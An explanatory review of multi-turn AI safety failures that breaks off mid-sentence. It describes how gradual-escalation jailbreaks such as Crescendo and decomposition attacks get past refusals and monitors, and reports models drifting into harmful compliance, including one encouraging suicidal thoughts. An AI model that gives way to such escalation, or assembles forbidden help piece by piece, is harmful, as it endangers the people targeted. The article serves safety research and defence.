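# Context drift and information aggregation in multi-turn AI safety failures

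## The two mechanisms and the terms used to describe them

A multi-turn safety failure occurs when an AI model, over the course of a conversation, gives harmful help that it would have refused if asked outright at the start. This happens in two ways. In *context drift*, the earlier conversation leads the model to answer a request it would have refused in a first message. In *information aggregation*, each answer is acceptable on its own, but the answers are harmful when combined. Transcripts of the two can look similar, long and innocent at the beginning, but a safeguard that works on one may have nothing to detect in the other.

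### How a model comes to answer or refuse

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further, in a stage called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as teaching the model to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant, out of the many it could play. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely during this stage. Most safety training uses short examples with a single harmful request in each (Salmani and Lewis, 2026, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*), so it only indirectly affects what a model does fifty messages into a conversation.

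A refusal can be partial. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a method that trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, which may mean giving a partial or general answer in place of the dangerous detail. Such answers are hard to classify as either refusal or compliance, and experimenters often have a judge, usually another model, label each answer safe or unsafe. The share labelled safe is the *safe-response rate*.

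Each message, from the user or from the model, is a *turn*, and all the earlier turns that the model can read make up the *history*. The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so when a user sends a fifth message, the software gives the model the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" for this reason, and OpenAI's developer documentation uses the same word. Anthropic is also testing an option that stores the conversation on its own servers so that it doesn't have to be sent again. The guide adds that developers can write the earlier assistant turns themselves instead of using Claude's replies. Anything in the history can influence the next answer, including the model's own earlier concessions.

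Refusal training is one layer of defence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls it brittle and describes the usual second layer, a separate classifier that monitors the traffic and can block it. Some classifiers evaluate one message in isolation. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates the model's answer in the context of the conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection as a third layer, alongside refusals and classifiers.

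### Context drift

Write $r$ for a request and $h$ for the history that precedes it. Context drift occurs when

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid r, h) < P(\text{refuse} \mid r, \text{no history}).$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same request. The definition uses probabilities because a model's output is partly random, so it sometimes answers a request that it refused on the previous attempt. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are the same at message 60 as at message 1, so starting a new conversation should restore the original refusal rate. Experimenters use this as a check, called the fresh-context test.

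In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot how to read his girlfriend's private messages without her knowledge. The model declines and suggests that he talk to her. Over the next thirty messages, he describes the relationship, his bad nights, and a lie he caught her in. He asks what signs of an affair people look for, and the model lists some. He asks whether he deserves the truth, and the model agrees that he does. Then he repeats his first question almost word for word, and the model gives him instructions. The model should not have given that last answer, and a reader could tell this without seeing the rest of the conversation.

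OpenAI has described this in ChatGPT. In an August 2025 post, the company wrote that in long exchanges, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." A person who brings up suicide might at first get the number of a crisis line, as OpenAI intends, and much later in the same conversation get a reply that the safeguards should have prevented. The post gives no figures for how often this happens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) significantly better than its predecessor did, including over longer trajectories.

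Experiments on long conversations do not always measure the inequality as written. Salmani and Lewis had a second copy of each model play a persistent user with a harmful aim, and found that the rate of safe responses fell as the conversation went on. But the simulated user writes a new message each turn, so the request changes over the conversation, and better wording could account for part of the fall. As evidence that the history matters, they report that the model's answers kept getting less safe while the user's messages generally grew milder, according to the classifier's labels. They concede that a message the classifier labels safe can still pursue the harmful aim indirectly.

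Conversation history can also make a model more likely to refuse, and sometimes it should. A question that seems ordinary by itself may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, and a good model is then more likely to refuse it than it would be without the history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to respond to such signs with more caution. The term "context drift" covers only cases where the history makes refusal less likely.

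### Information aggregation

Information aggregation occurs when several answers, each acceptable alone, together provide knowledge or help that the model would have refused to give. People cause it deliberately through *decomposition*, splitting a task that the model would refuse into smaller requests that look harmless.

Suppose a burglar wants to know when a family's house will be empty. A model would refuse to tell him if he asked directly and gave his reason. He has heard from a neighbour that the family's daughter has qualified for this year's regional youth chess final and that her parents will travel with her. Over several days, he asks the model when the local schools have their autumn break, where the final takes place, whether it runs over two days, and when the last train back leaves on the Saturday. Every answer is on a public web page, and a chess parent who asked the same questions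 should get the same replies. The conclusion that the house will be empty on Saturday night appears nowhere in the transcript, because the burglar reached it himself by combining the answers with what the neighbour said, which he never told the model.

In this case, the model's tendency to refuse need not have changed. He could have learned the same things by asking each question in a new conversation, from a different account or to a different company's model, whereas context drift requires a conversation history.

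Pramod and colleagues give decomposition a formal definition. A user with a harmful intent $h$ (here the letter stands for the intent, not the history) issues sub-requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ such that

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \text{ for every } i,$$

or in words, the requests together can accomplish the intent and none of them can do so individually. This is a weaker condition than the one for information aggregation. A step can fall short of the whole goal and still be plainly harmful, and their own running example contains such steps: an agent, a model that acts through software tools, sends out a phishing email and collects passwords long before it completes the final theft. Results on "decomposition attacks" can therefore mix cases in which every step is acceptable with cases in which a careful reader could have objected to one of them.

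### Security adversaries and inferential adversaries

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) describes a *security adversary* as an attacker who wants to force a particular kind of output, as in a jailbreak. For every input $q$ there is a set $T_q$ of outputs that the model must not return. The attacker scores 1 if the model's answer is in $T_q$ and 0 otherwise, and the model is secure only if no input ever scores 1.

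An *inferential adversary* tries to learn the answer to a forbidden question by asking the model other questions. The attacker starts with some belief about the answer and succeeds to the degree that the replies strengthen belief in the right one. Glukhov and colleagues give a formula for this increase. It depends on what the attacker already knew, so the same replies may leak a good deal to a novice and nothing to an expert. The attacker can succeed without any reply belonging to a forbidden set.

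Security adversaries use context drift, while inferential adversaries use information aggregation. Glukhov and colleagues classify multi-turn jailbreaks, which escalate gradually from harmless exchanges to problematic ones, as security attacks. However many turns they take, these jailbreaks must end in an output that the model should never produce, so an output filter has something to block. Their own decomposition attack doesn't need such an output. One model starts with a malicious question, asks another model innocuous-looking subquestions, and combines the answers. They therefore argue that making models robust against jailbreaks cannot be enough for safety, because a model that is never jailbroken can still reveal the same knowledge in pieces.

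The types of adversary do not always match the mechanisms. "Adversary" implies intent, but a person in crisis who talks to a chatbot for weeks can cause context drift without trying to. Whether any single answer is forbidden is also a better guide to classifying a case than whether something was split up. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter the pieces of a harmful question through computer code and have the model reassemble them. This looks like decomposition, but the model ends up answering the forbidden question, so the attacker is a security adversary.

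Some failures fit neither definition well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can be clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message. A model that misses the intent and answers normally has not become less willing to refuse, as it would have in context drift. The harm also does not have to come from combining several answers, as it does in information aggregation, because a single answer may cause all of it when given to this particular user.

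### Other meanings of "drift"

The meaning of "drift" varies between papers, and occasionally within one. The abstract of *Drift No More?* (2025), by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, defines context drift as the gradual divergence of a model's outputs from behaviour consistent with the user's goal. Their review of earlier work narrows the term to the loss or corruption of relevant information in the conversation, and contrasts it with "alignment drift", a departure from intended policies or values. Weakening refusals would count as alignment drift.

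Dongre and colleagues had models rewrite a text under fixed rules while the instructions conflicted with those rules, or play the customers of a shop or an airline. At every turn, they measured context drift by comparing each model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, their stand-in for goal-consistent behaviour. The drift settled around a stable level instead of continuing to grow, and in the customer simulations, reminders of the goal reduced it by about 6 to 12 percent on average. These results do not show that refusals also stabilise, because the tasks tested whether models kept to a goal or a format, not whether they refused harmful requests. The paper leaves safety-critical settings to future work.

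"Persona drift" has two nearly opposite senses. Lu and colleagues use it to mean a model's movement away from its default assistant character, which they track in the model's internal activations. This tends to happen when users are emotionally vulnerable or demand that the model reflect on its own workings, while coding questions keep the model in character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the phrase for divergence from an assigned role, and some of the research it reviews found models reverting to their defaults. Drift away from the assistant character could well be one cause of context drift. In a conversation that Lu and colleagues simulated, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from that character and ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts. Drift from an assigned role can be as minor as a model dropping an accent.

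"Instruction drift" usually refers to a model's weakening adherence to its original instructions, and *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) coins "structural drift" for any drift that would remain under idealised conditions. The terms in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) come closest to matching the division between the two mechanisms. The paper tracks "refusal softening" and "accumulated disclosures" as separate variables, along with "semantic drift".

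A long history can also make a model less accurate, which is a separate problem. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered about 60 percent of questions correctly in the first five turns, but only about 10 percent after turn 20. Harder questions did not explain the drop, because it also occurred in dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout. Between turns 21 and 100 of those dialogues, the models answered 10 to 14 percent correctly with the full history and 82 to 86 percent with a verified summary instead. A model whose accuracy has dropped in this way might comply with a harmful request but get the answer wrong.

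### Recall, false positives and AUC

Whether a detector examines one message or months of activity, it usually produces a score, and an operator chooses the threshold at which it flags a case. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

A hypothetical detector scores nine conversations from 1 to 10. The four harmful ones get 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five harmless ones get 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 6, the detector flags scores of 6 or higher. It catches three of the four harmful conversations and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones, so its recall is 75 percent and its false-positive rate is 20 percent. Raising the threshold to 8 eliminates the false positive but lowers recall to 50 percent.

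*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful conversation scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on where the threshold is set, as Google's developer page on the measure notes, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how any one of them would perform in use.

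Harmful conversations are rare in real use. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a false-positive rate of 1 percent produces about 10,000 false alarms, against at most 100 true ones, so researchers often report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues hold that rate below 10 percent. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues flags 0.05 percent of real traffic, and they write that a rate of 0.38 percent limited the usefulness of its predecessor. A rate of 10 percent would be far too high for blocking conversations, but it is tolerable where a flag only leads to a closer look. An intermediate version of Cunningham and colleagues' system passed roughly that share of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute.

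None of these measures reflects when a monitor raises its flag. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues propose reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks, but every monitor they tested did poorly at raising its first flag after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harm was complete.

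## How conversation history changes what a model refuses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation or a representation. A mechanism called attention lets earlier tokens influence the numbers for later ones, so "bank" gets different numbers after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. In the same way, a request can get different numbers at message 60 than at message 1. Whether the model refuses depends on these numbers, so researchers trying to explain context drift look at how the conversation history changes them.

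### The same answer with and without the conversation

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studies Crescendo, a jailbreak that opens with innocuous questions and then builds on the model's own replies to approach something it would normally refuse. The paper tests the attack on the standard version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and on a version with "circuit breakers", extra training meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of single-prompt attacks to 3.8 percent on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54 percent of the time against the version with circuit breakers, compared with 64 percent against the standard version.

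To find out why, the researchers first trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise "harmful" activations. They trained it on activations recorded from 2,400 benign and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and one response, to tell the two apart token by token. The probe was right more than 99 percent of the time on exchanges not used in training.

They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, which they had conducted by hand, and kept the harmful final answer fixed while varying how much of the conversation came before it. If a conversation consists of prompts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the model received only the last $k$ exchanges:

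$$x_k = (p_{n-k+1}, r_{n-k+1}, \dots, p_n, r_n).$$

The probe examined only the tokens of $r_n$, so it always classified the same words. As $k$ increased, it tended to classify fewer of them as harmful, usually with a sharp drop between $k=1$ and $k=2$. With the full conversation as context, the answer was closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct statement of the harmful request, the same answer moved back towards the harmful examples.

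They suggest this happens because no single Crescendo prompt contains much explicit harm, so the model's representations stay in the region associated with ordinary requests. By the last turn, the conversation has supplied everything the model needs to produce the harmful answer, and the model still represents that answer as benign. In the earlier example of the man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages, thirty turns about trust could lead a model to process the final instructions as more relationship advice.

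The experiment doesn't establish that this shift causes compliance, because the researchers did not alter the activations directly to see whether the model would then refuse. The probe was also trained on single exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly detect some other difference between those and Crescendo conversations. In addition, the last message of a Crescendo attack may refer to its subject only with a pronoun. Removing the history then changes what the user is asking for, but context drift is defined by comparing the same request with and without a history.

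*ALTSTEER* (2026) includes a small test with harmful requests that were explicit and complete. The test placed one benign exchange on a related topic before each request and checked for an internal signal associated with refusal. The signal was active for 93.0 percent of the requests without the exchange and 89.5 percent with it. One benign exchange therefore made little difference to the signal, though a longer conversation of, say, thirty exchanges might have a larger effect.

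In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran Crescendo and two other kinds of attack on three small models and read the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model answered. For each model they computed a "harmfulness direction", the average activation for harmful conversations minus the average for benign ones. Harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as the attacks went on, and were easiest to separate when the model had the full history. But the harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the direction separating successful attacks from failed ones, a rough proxy for refusal, so a model may represent a conversation as harmful and still comply.

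These findings and those of Bullwinkel and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The probe in the earlier study had learned to recognise harm only in single exchanges, while the direction that worked best for Husieva and Alvarez came from multi-turn attacks. The history may leave the harm visible in the activations, but in a form that training on single prompts didn't teach the model to refuse. This explanation is plausible but not established. Husieva and Alvarez note that later attack messages may simply be more explicit and therefore easier to separate, and they do not claim to have found a causal mechanism.

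### Drift away from the assistant character

Lu and colleagues measured something broader than harmfulness, namely how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including analyst, tutor, ghost and leviathan. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 responses. A judge model discarded those that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role. They also computed an average for the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between that average and the mean of the vectors for fully played roles:

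$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}.$$

As a check, they found the direction along which the role vectors varied most. It resembled the axis in all three models, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). But the axis may not be the only direction that captures the assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar direction and treats it only as a measuring scale.

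The researchers placed each reply on the axis by averaging the model's activations over all the reply's tokens and projecting the result onto $v$. A high value means the model is close to its default character. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, and moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

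A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. The model does not seem to drift further with every turn regardless of what the user says, but the history still matters because it affects what the user writes next.

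A model that has answered harmful questions can also start refusing them again. In one conversation, Qwen accepted the role of a broker of inside information and answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations returned to the normal assistant range. It then refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

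In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found little sign of accumulation, this time in real working sessions. They collected 57 long sessions with AI agents, mostly for programming, and copied the context at several points. After each copied context, they asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. In one session used to compare models, 17 of 23 models sounded less like a standard assistant by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all the sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Shuffled text, or text from an unrelated session, produced a similar shift.

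The size of the effect is uncertain, because five families of judge models gave conflicting results even for its average direction. The effect also varies widely among recent models. In a September 2026 extension, Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. A model's willingness to name a favourite programming language is also not evidence that it has become more willing to help with a crime.

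Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant character goes with harmful answers. They first gave a model one of the 275 roles and asked it a harmless question, then asked a harmful one in the second turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models very rarely gave a harmful reply after a first reply near the assistant end. The role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

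### Activation capping as a causal test

That correlation could arise without the axis having any effect of its own, since a prompt might both move the activations and, separately, make harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues therefore changed the activations directly, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, they replace each activation $h$ as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

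Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection onto the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections they recorded, which is roughly where a typical assistant reply falls. They applied the method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

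The test of capping used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply. Without intervention, such prompts had produced harmful responses 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

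The weights and prompts were the same in both conditions, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour. The researchers also replayed several long conversations with the user's messages unchanged. In the one where Llama had ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognised signs of serious distress and suggested that the user also seek connection with other people.

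The result leaves much open about context drift because the 60 percent figure comes from prompts that assign a persona outright, and the evidence from long conversations is a handful of replays. In a real conversation, the user might have responded differently to the capped replies. The researchers also chose the layers and the value of $\tau$ by comparing results on these same tests, which may have inflated the figure somewhat. None of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

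An intervention can make a model safer without reversing whatever made it unsafe. To show that movement along the axis weakens refusals, one would have to move a model by the same amount without the conversation and see refusals weaken as much. Lu and colleagues did something close to this when they steered models away from the assistant end. Jailbreaks succeeded only slightly more often, but they already succeeded most of the time, so the rate had limited room to rise. The axis may also have more to do with how a model answers than with whether it refuses. When the researchers steered models towards the assistant end, refusals increased only slightly and only in some models, and most of the improvement came from harmless answers to the same questions.

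### The model's own earlier replies

Because language models are trained to continue text, they tend to continue the patterns in a conversation, including those in their own earlier replies. Salmani and Lewis suggest that this contributed to the fall in safe responses they measured, because each concession a model makes stays in the history and makes another more likely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how the model's earlier replies affected its final answer in their five Crescendo conversations by blocking attention between the two. In some conversations, the probe then classified more of the answer as harmful, which suggests that the earlier replies had been pushing the model towards the benign region. In others, blocking attention made much less difference, so the user's messages probably mattered more. The researchers also pasted each conversation into a single user message, so that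 nothing marked the replies as the model's own. The results were nearly identical. The content of the replies could matter, but marking them as the model's own did not seem to add to their effect.

In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure, in which a model doesn't follow the developer's system instructions when they conflict with the user's request. System instructions are supposed to take priority. For example, they might require two paragraphs in capital letters while the user asks for one paragraph in lower case. A version of Llama 3.1 8B specially trained to prioritize system instructions followed them in 27 percent of conflicts in single-turn tests, but in only 13 percent in multi-turn tests.

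The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies in two ways. In the "neutral" condition, every reply became the same stock offer of help. The "context ignorance" condition kept the conversation history but used replies that GPT-4o had written to versions of the user's messages without the conflicting instructions. Neutral replies reduced the loss of obedience, and GPT-4o's replies reduced it further. Liu and colleagues think the original replies acted as examples of the user's preferred format, which the model kept copying. That would explain why replacing them with good examples worked better than replacing them with uninformative ones.

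This experiment measured obedience to system instructions, mostly about format, rather than refusal. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mainly through training and don't need an instruction in the conversation, so earlier replies might affect refusals differently. The loss also did not occur in every model, since the same Llama model without the special training did better in multi-turn conflicts (31 percent) than in single-turn ones (15 percent).

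A larger study of ordinary tasks also found effects in both directions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models tasks such as coding, mathematics and summarising, with the requirements spread over several messages. They replayed 2,973 of the conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged". The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. For DeepSeek V3.2 it fell by 0.149, and scores on coding tasks also fell, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful work.

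Replacing replies with one word also shortens the history, which could have explained the gain. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply in a subset of 264 conversations. The gain was almost the same, 0.068 compared with 0.069, so the content of the replies mattered independently of their length. In another test, they selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 64 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. The reply's distance from the final message made almost no difference.

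Conversation length alone has no consistent effect on how often models refuse. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to agents' tasks, and some models refused more often while others refused less. There is less evidence on how earlier replies affect refusals, but *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that inserting a refusal into the history made later compliance less likely.

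### Whether drift settles at a level

If each concession makes the next more likely, refusals might be expected to go on weakening for as long as the conversation lasts. Dongre and colleagues offer a mathematical model to explain why the drift in their experiments levelled off instead. Their measure at turn $t$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the test model's predictions for the next token, $q_t$, and GPT-4.1's, $p_t$:

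$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $y$. If the two models make identical predictions, $D_t$ is zero. If only two tokens were possible, and GPT-4.1 gave each a probability of 50 percent while the test model gave them 90 and 10 percent, $D_t$ would be about 0.37.

The divergence then changes from turn to turn according to

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

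where $g_t$ is a systematic tendency, $\eta_t$ is random variation within fixed limits, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder of the goal. If $g_t$ tends to lower the divergence when it is high and raise it when it is low, the process settles around an equilibrium $D^*$, where the expected change is zero. A reminder should move this level down.

To estimate the level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, to data from their eight-turn rewriting task. A negative $b$ means that high values tend to fall. The estimated level is $D^* = -a/b$, where the line crosses zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. With reminders, it fell to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, the level rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the researchers describe the downward shift as consistent.

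The negative slopes are weaker evidence for a restoring force than they may appear. Suppose that the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next. An unusually high value would still tend to precede a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. Four of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues report lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The steepest, −2.44, actually contradicts the idea of settling. Under the fitted line,

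$$D_{t+1} - D^* = (1+b)(D_t - D^*),$$

so with $b = -2.44$ each deviation would be 1.44 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. That is probably noise from short conversations. The data do count against runaway growth over eight turns, but they say little about what holds the divergence in place.

Applying the model to refusals would require a different measure. GPT-4.1 is given the same conversation as the test model, so if the history led both to stop refusing, the divergence could stay near zero. A better reference would be the test model's own answer to the same request in a new conversation. KL divergence also counts every difference in wording, while a refusal may depend on the first few words of the answer, so the divergence could stay steady while refusals disappeared.

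A refusal rate can't fall below zero, so any decline must eventually stop, and it matters where the rate settles and how soon. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy settled at only 10 to 14 percent. Salmani and Lewis measured lower safe-response rates after about a hundred messages than after about a dozen, so those rates had not settled early. The decline isn't always steady. In *TAF-MED* (2026), where users said that they intended to treat themselves, the share of unsafe answers was 26 percent on the first turn, 63 percent on the second and 53 percent on the third, but three turns are too few to show where it would settle. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that long conversations between two models tend to move from debate towards agreement. A model that settled into agreeing with its user might refuse less than it did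 at the start.

Even a high, stable rate of safe answers would offer limited protection against a persistent user. If a model answered safely 95 percent of the time and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, which a later refusal would not undo.

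## How far refusals weaken in long conversations

Most multi-turn safety tests last three to ten turns, and automated attacks usually stop as soon as they succeed. Salmani and Lewis ran conversations to about a hundred messages, continued past the first unsafe answer, and measured the safe-response rate throughout. The rate ended below 50 percent in every combination of model and request they tested.

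### A persistent user over a hundred messages

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, either for medical guidance that should come from a professional, such as how to dose a drug, or for dangerous information about building weapons. They have not published the wording of either request.

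A second copy of the same model then played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original aim. It relied on persistence alone, without encoded text, invented personas or other standard jailbreak methods. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis number the messages by depth, starting with the opening request at depth 0. The model's answers have odd numbers and the simulated user's messages have even ones, so depth 11 is the model's sixth answer and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

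The short conversations come from full trees. The model wrote two answers to the opening request, the user wrote two replies to each answer, and so on to depth 11, which gives $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ complete conversations per tree. Each combination of model and request has ten trees. A full tree to depth 101 would be impossibly large, so the long conversations are single sampled paths, 2,500 for each combination. The table shows the share of answers that the classifier labelled safe.

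| Model | Request | First answer | Sixth answer | Fifty-first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The rate fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first answer and the sixth, then by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 answers. A test of about ten messages would have shown most of the decline, but not that it continues.

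The first-answer rates in the tree experiment are imprecise because each comes from only 20 answers, two from each of ten trees. A model that answered unsafely 10 percent of the time would still give 20 safe answers in a row about one time in eight. There are more later answers, but they are not independent, because conversations in a tree share their early messages. One concession at depth 3 appears in the history of 256 of the tree's 2,048 final answers. Neither problem could plausibly produce a fall of this size in all six combinations.

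The rates also understate how many conversations contained an unsafe answer, because a conversation with one at depth 5 and a refusal at depth 11 counts as safe at depth 11.

### Whether the user became more persuasive

Better wording by the simulated user could explain part of the fall, but Salmani and Lewis found that the user's messages grew milder, which is evidence against this explanation. Early in the conversations, Llama Guard labelled many of the user's messages unsafe and most of the model's answers safe. After about depth 30 or 40, it labelled around half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation. The share of the model's answers labelled safe stayed lower than that and fell again near the end. If the model had been reacting only to the latest message, milder messages should have brought its refusals back.

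This is good evidence that the user did not succeed by making increasingly explicit demands. It is weaker evidence that the user did not become more persuasive, because Llama Guard assesses how harmful a message is, not how likely it is to work. A request to expand on an unsafe answer looks harmless, but it is still a request for more unsafe content. The user may even have become milder because the model was already cooperating. Salmani and Lewis conclude only that explicit harmfulness in the latest message cannot account for the decline.

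The simulated user may also have stopped acting as an attacker. Safety-trained models are not always reliable in that role. When Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) tested models as hostile users for *SAGE*, some repeated themselves, lost track of the conversation or refused to attack. If something similar happened here, the answers got worse even as the attack weakened, which would strengthen the case that the conversation history matters.

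Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length itself causes the decline. The number of messages, the repetitions of the request, the user's arguments and the model's concessions all increase as a conversation continues, and the study's design cannot separate their effects. They also describe the study as a proof of concept, since two requests cannot show how common the problem is across harmful requests.

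Relying on one judge is a further weakness, particularly for the medical request, because human readers or another classifier might disagree with Llama Guard about a partial answer or general medical information. Hostility earlier in the conversation may also affect the labels. A classifier that reads the whole conversation may label an answer unsafe that it would have passed if given the answer alone. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing labels made with and without the conversation as an initial check, but they don't give the results.

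### More turns and more chances to fail

Jindal and colleagues, at Microsoft, also concluded that safety declines as conversations get longer. They ran 6,300 conversations with seven older models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 2 family, using Mistral 7B to play users with 32 different personalities. The share of harmful conversations was 5.7 percent when the maximum length was five turns, 6.7 percent at six and 7.9 percent at seven. But a conversation counted as harmful if it contained at least one harmful turn, so the increase may simply reflect that longer conversations had more chances to include one.

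A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, even if it is no more likely to fail on any one turn. If every turn carried the same independent risk of about 1.2 percent, the expected shares of conversations with a failure would be 5.7, 6.8 and 7.9 percent, almost exactly what Jindal and colleagues measured. Their overall result can therefore be explained without context drift.

The Phi-3 models are a possible exception. When the maximum length increased from five turns to seven, the share of their conversations that were harmful rose from 6.6 to 11.5 percent, whereas a constant risk per turn would have raised it to about 9.1 percent. Jindal and colleagues observed that these models refused early in a conversation but not in later turns. Refusals also became more common with the longer limit, rising from 13.8 to 19.7 percent of conversations for GPT-4o and from 49.7 to 58.8 percent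 for the Llama 2 models. Harmful answers can become more common at the same time, because a model can refuse at one point in a conversation and give a harmful answer at another.

Salmani and Lewis avoid this problem by calculating a separate rate at each depth. In their results, the fifty-first answers were less safe than the sixth. If the risk per answer were constant, the two would be equally safe.

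### Length without persuasion

In December 2025, *When Refusals Fail* tested the effect of length alone by filling the context with text that was not meant to persuade the model. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, for agents with simulated tools. The paper took the easiest version of each of the benchmark's 44 tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, made up of random tokens, fiction, articles on related subjects or descriptions of other tasks.

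With random tokens, the four models they tested behaved quite differently:

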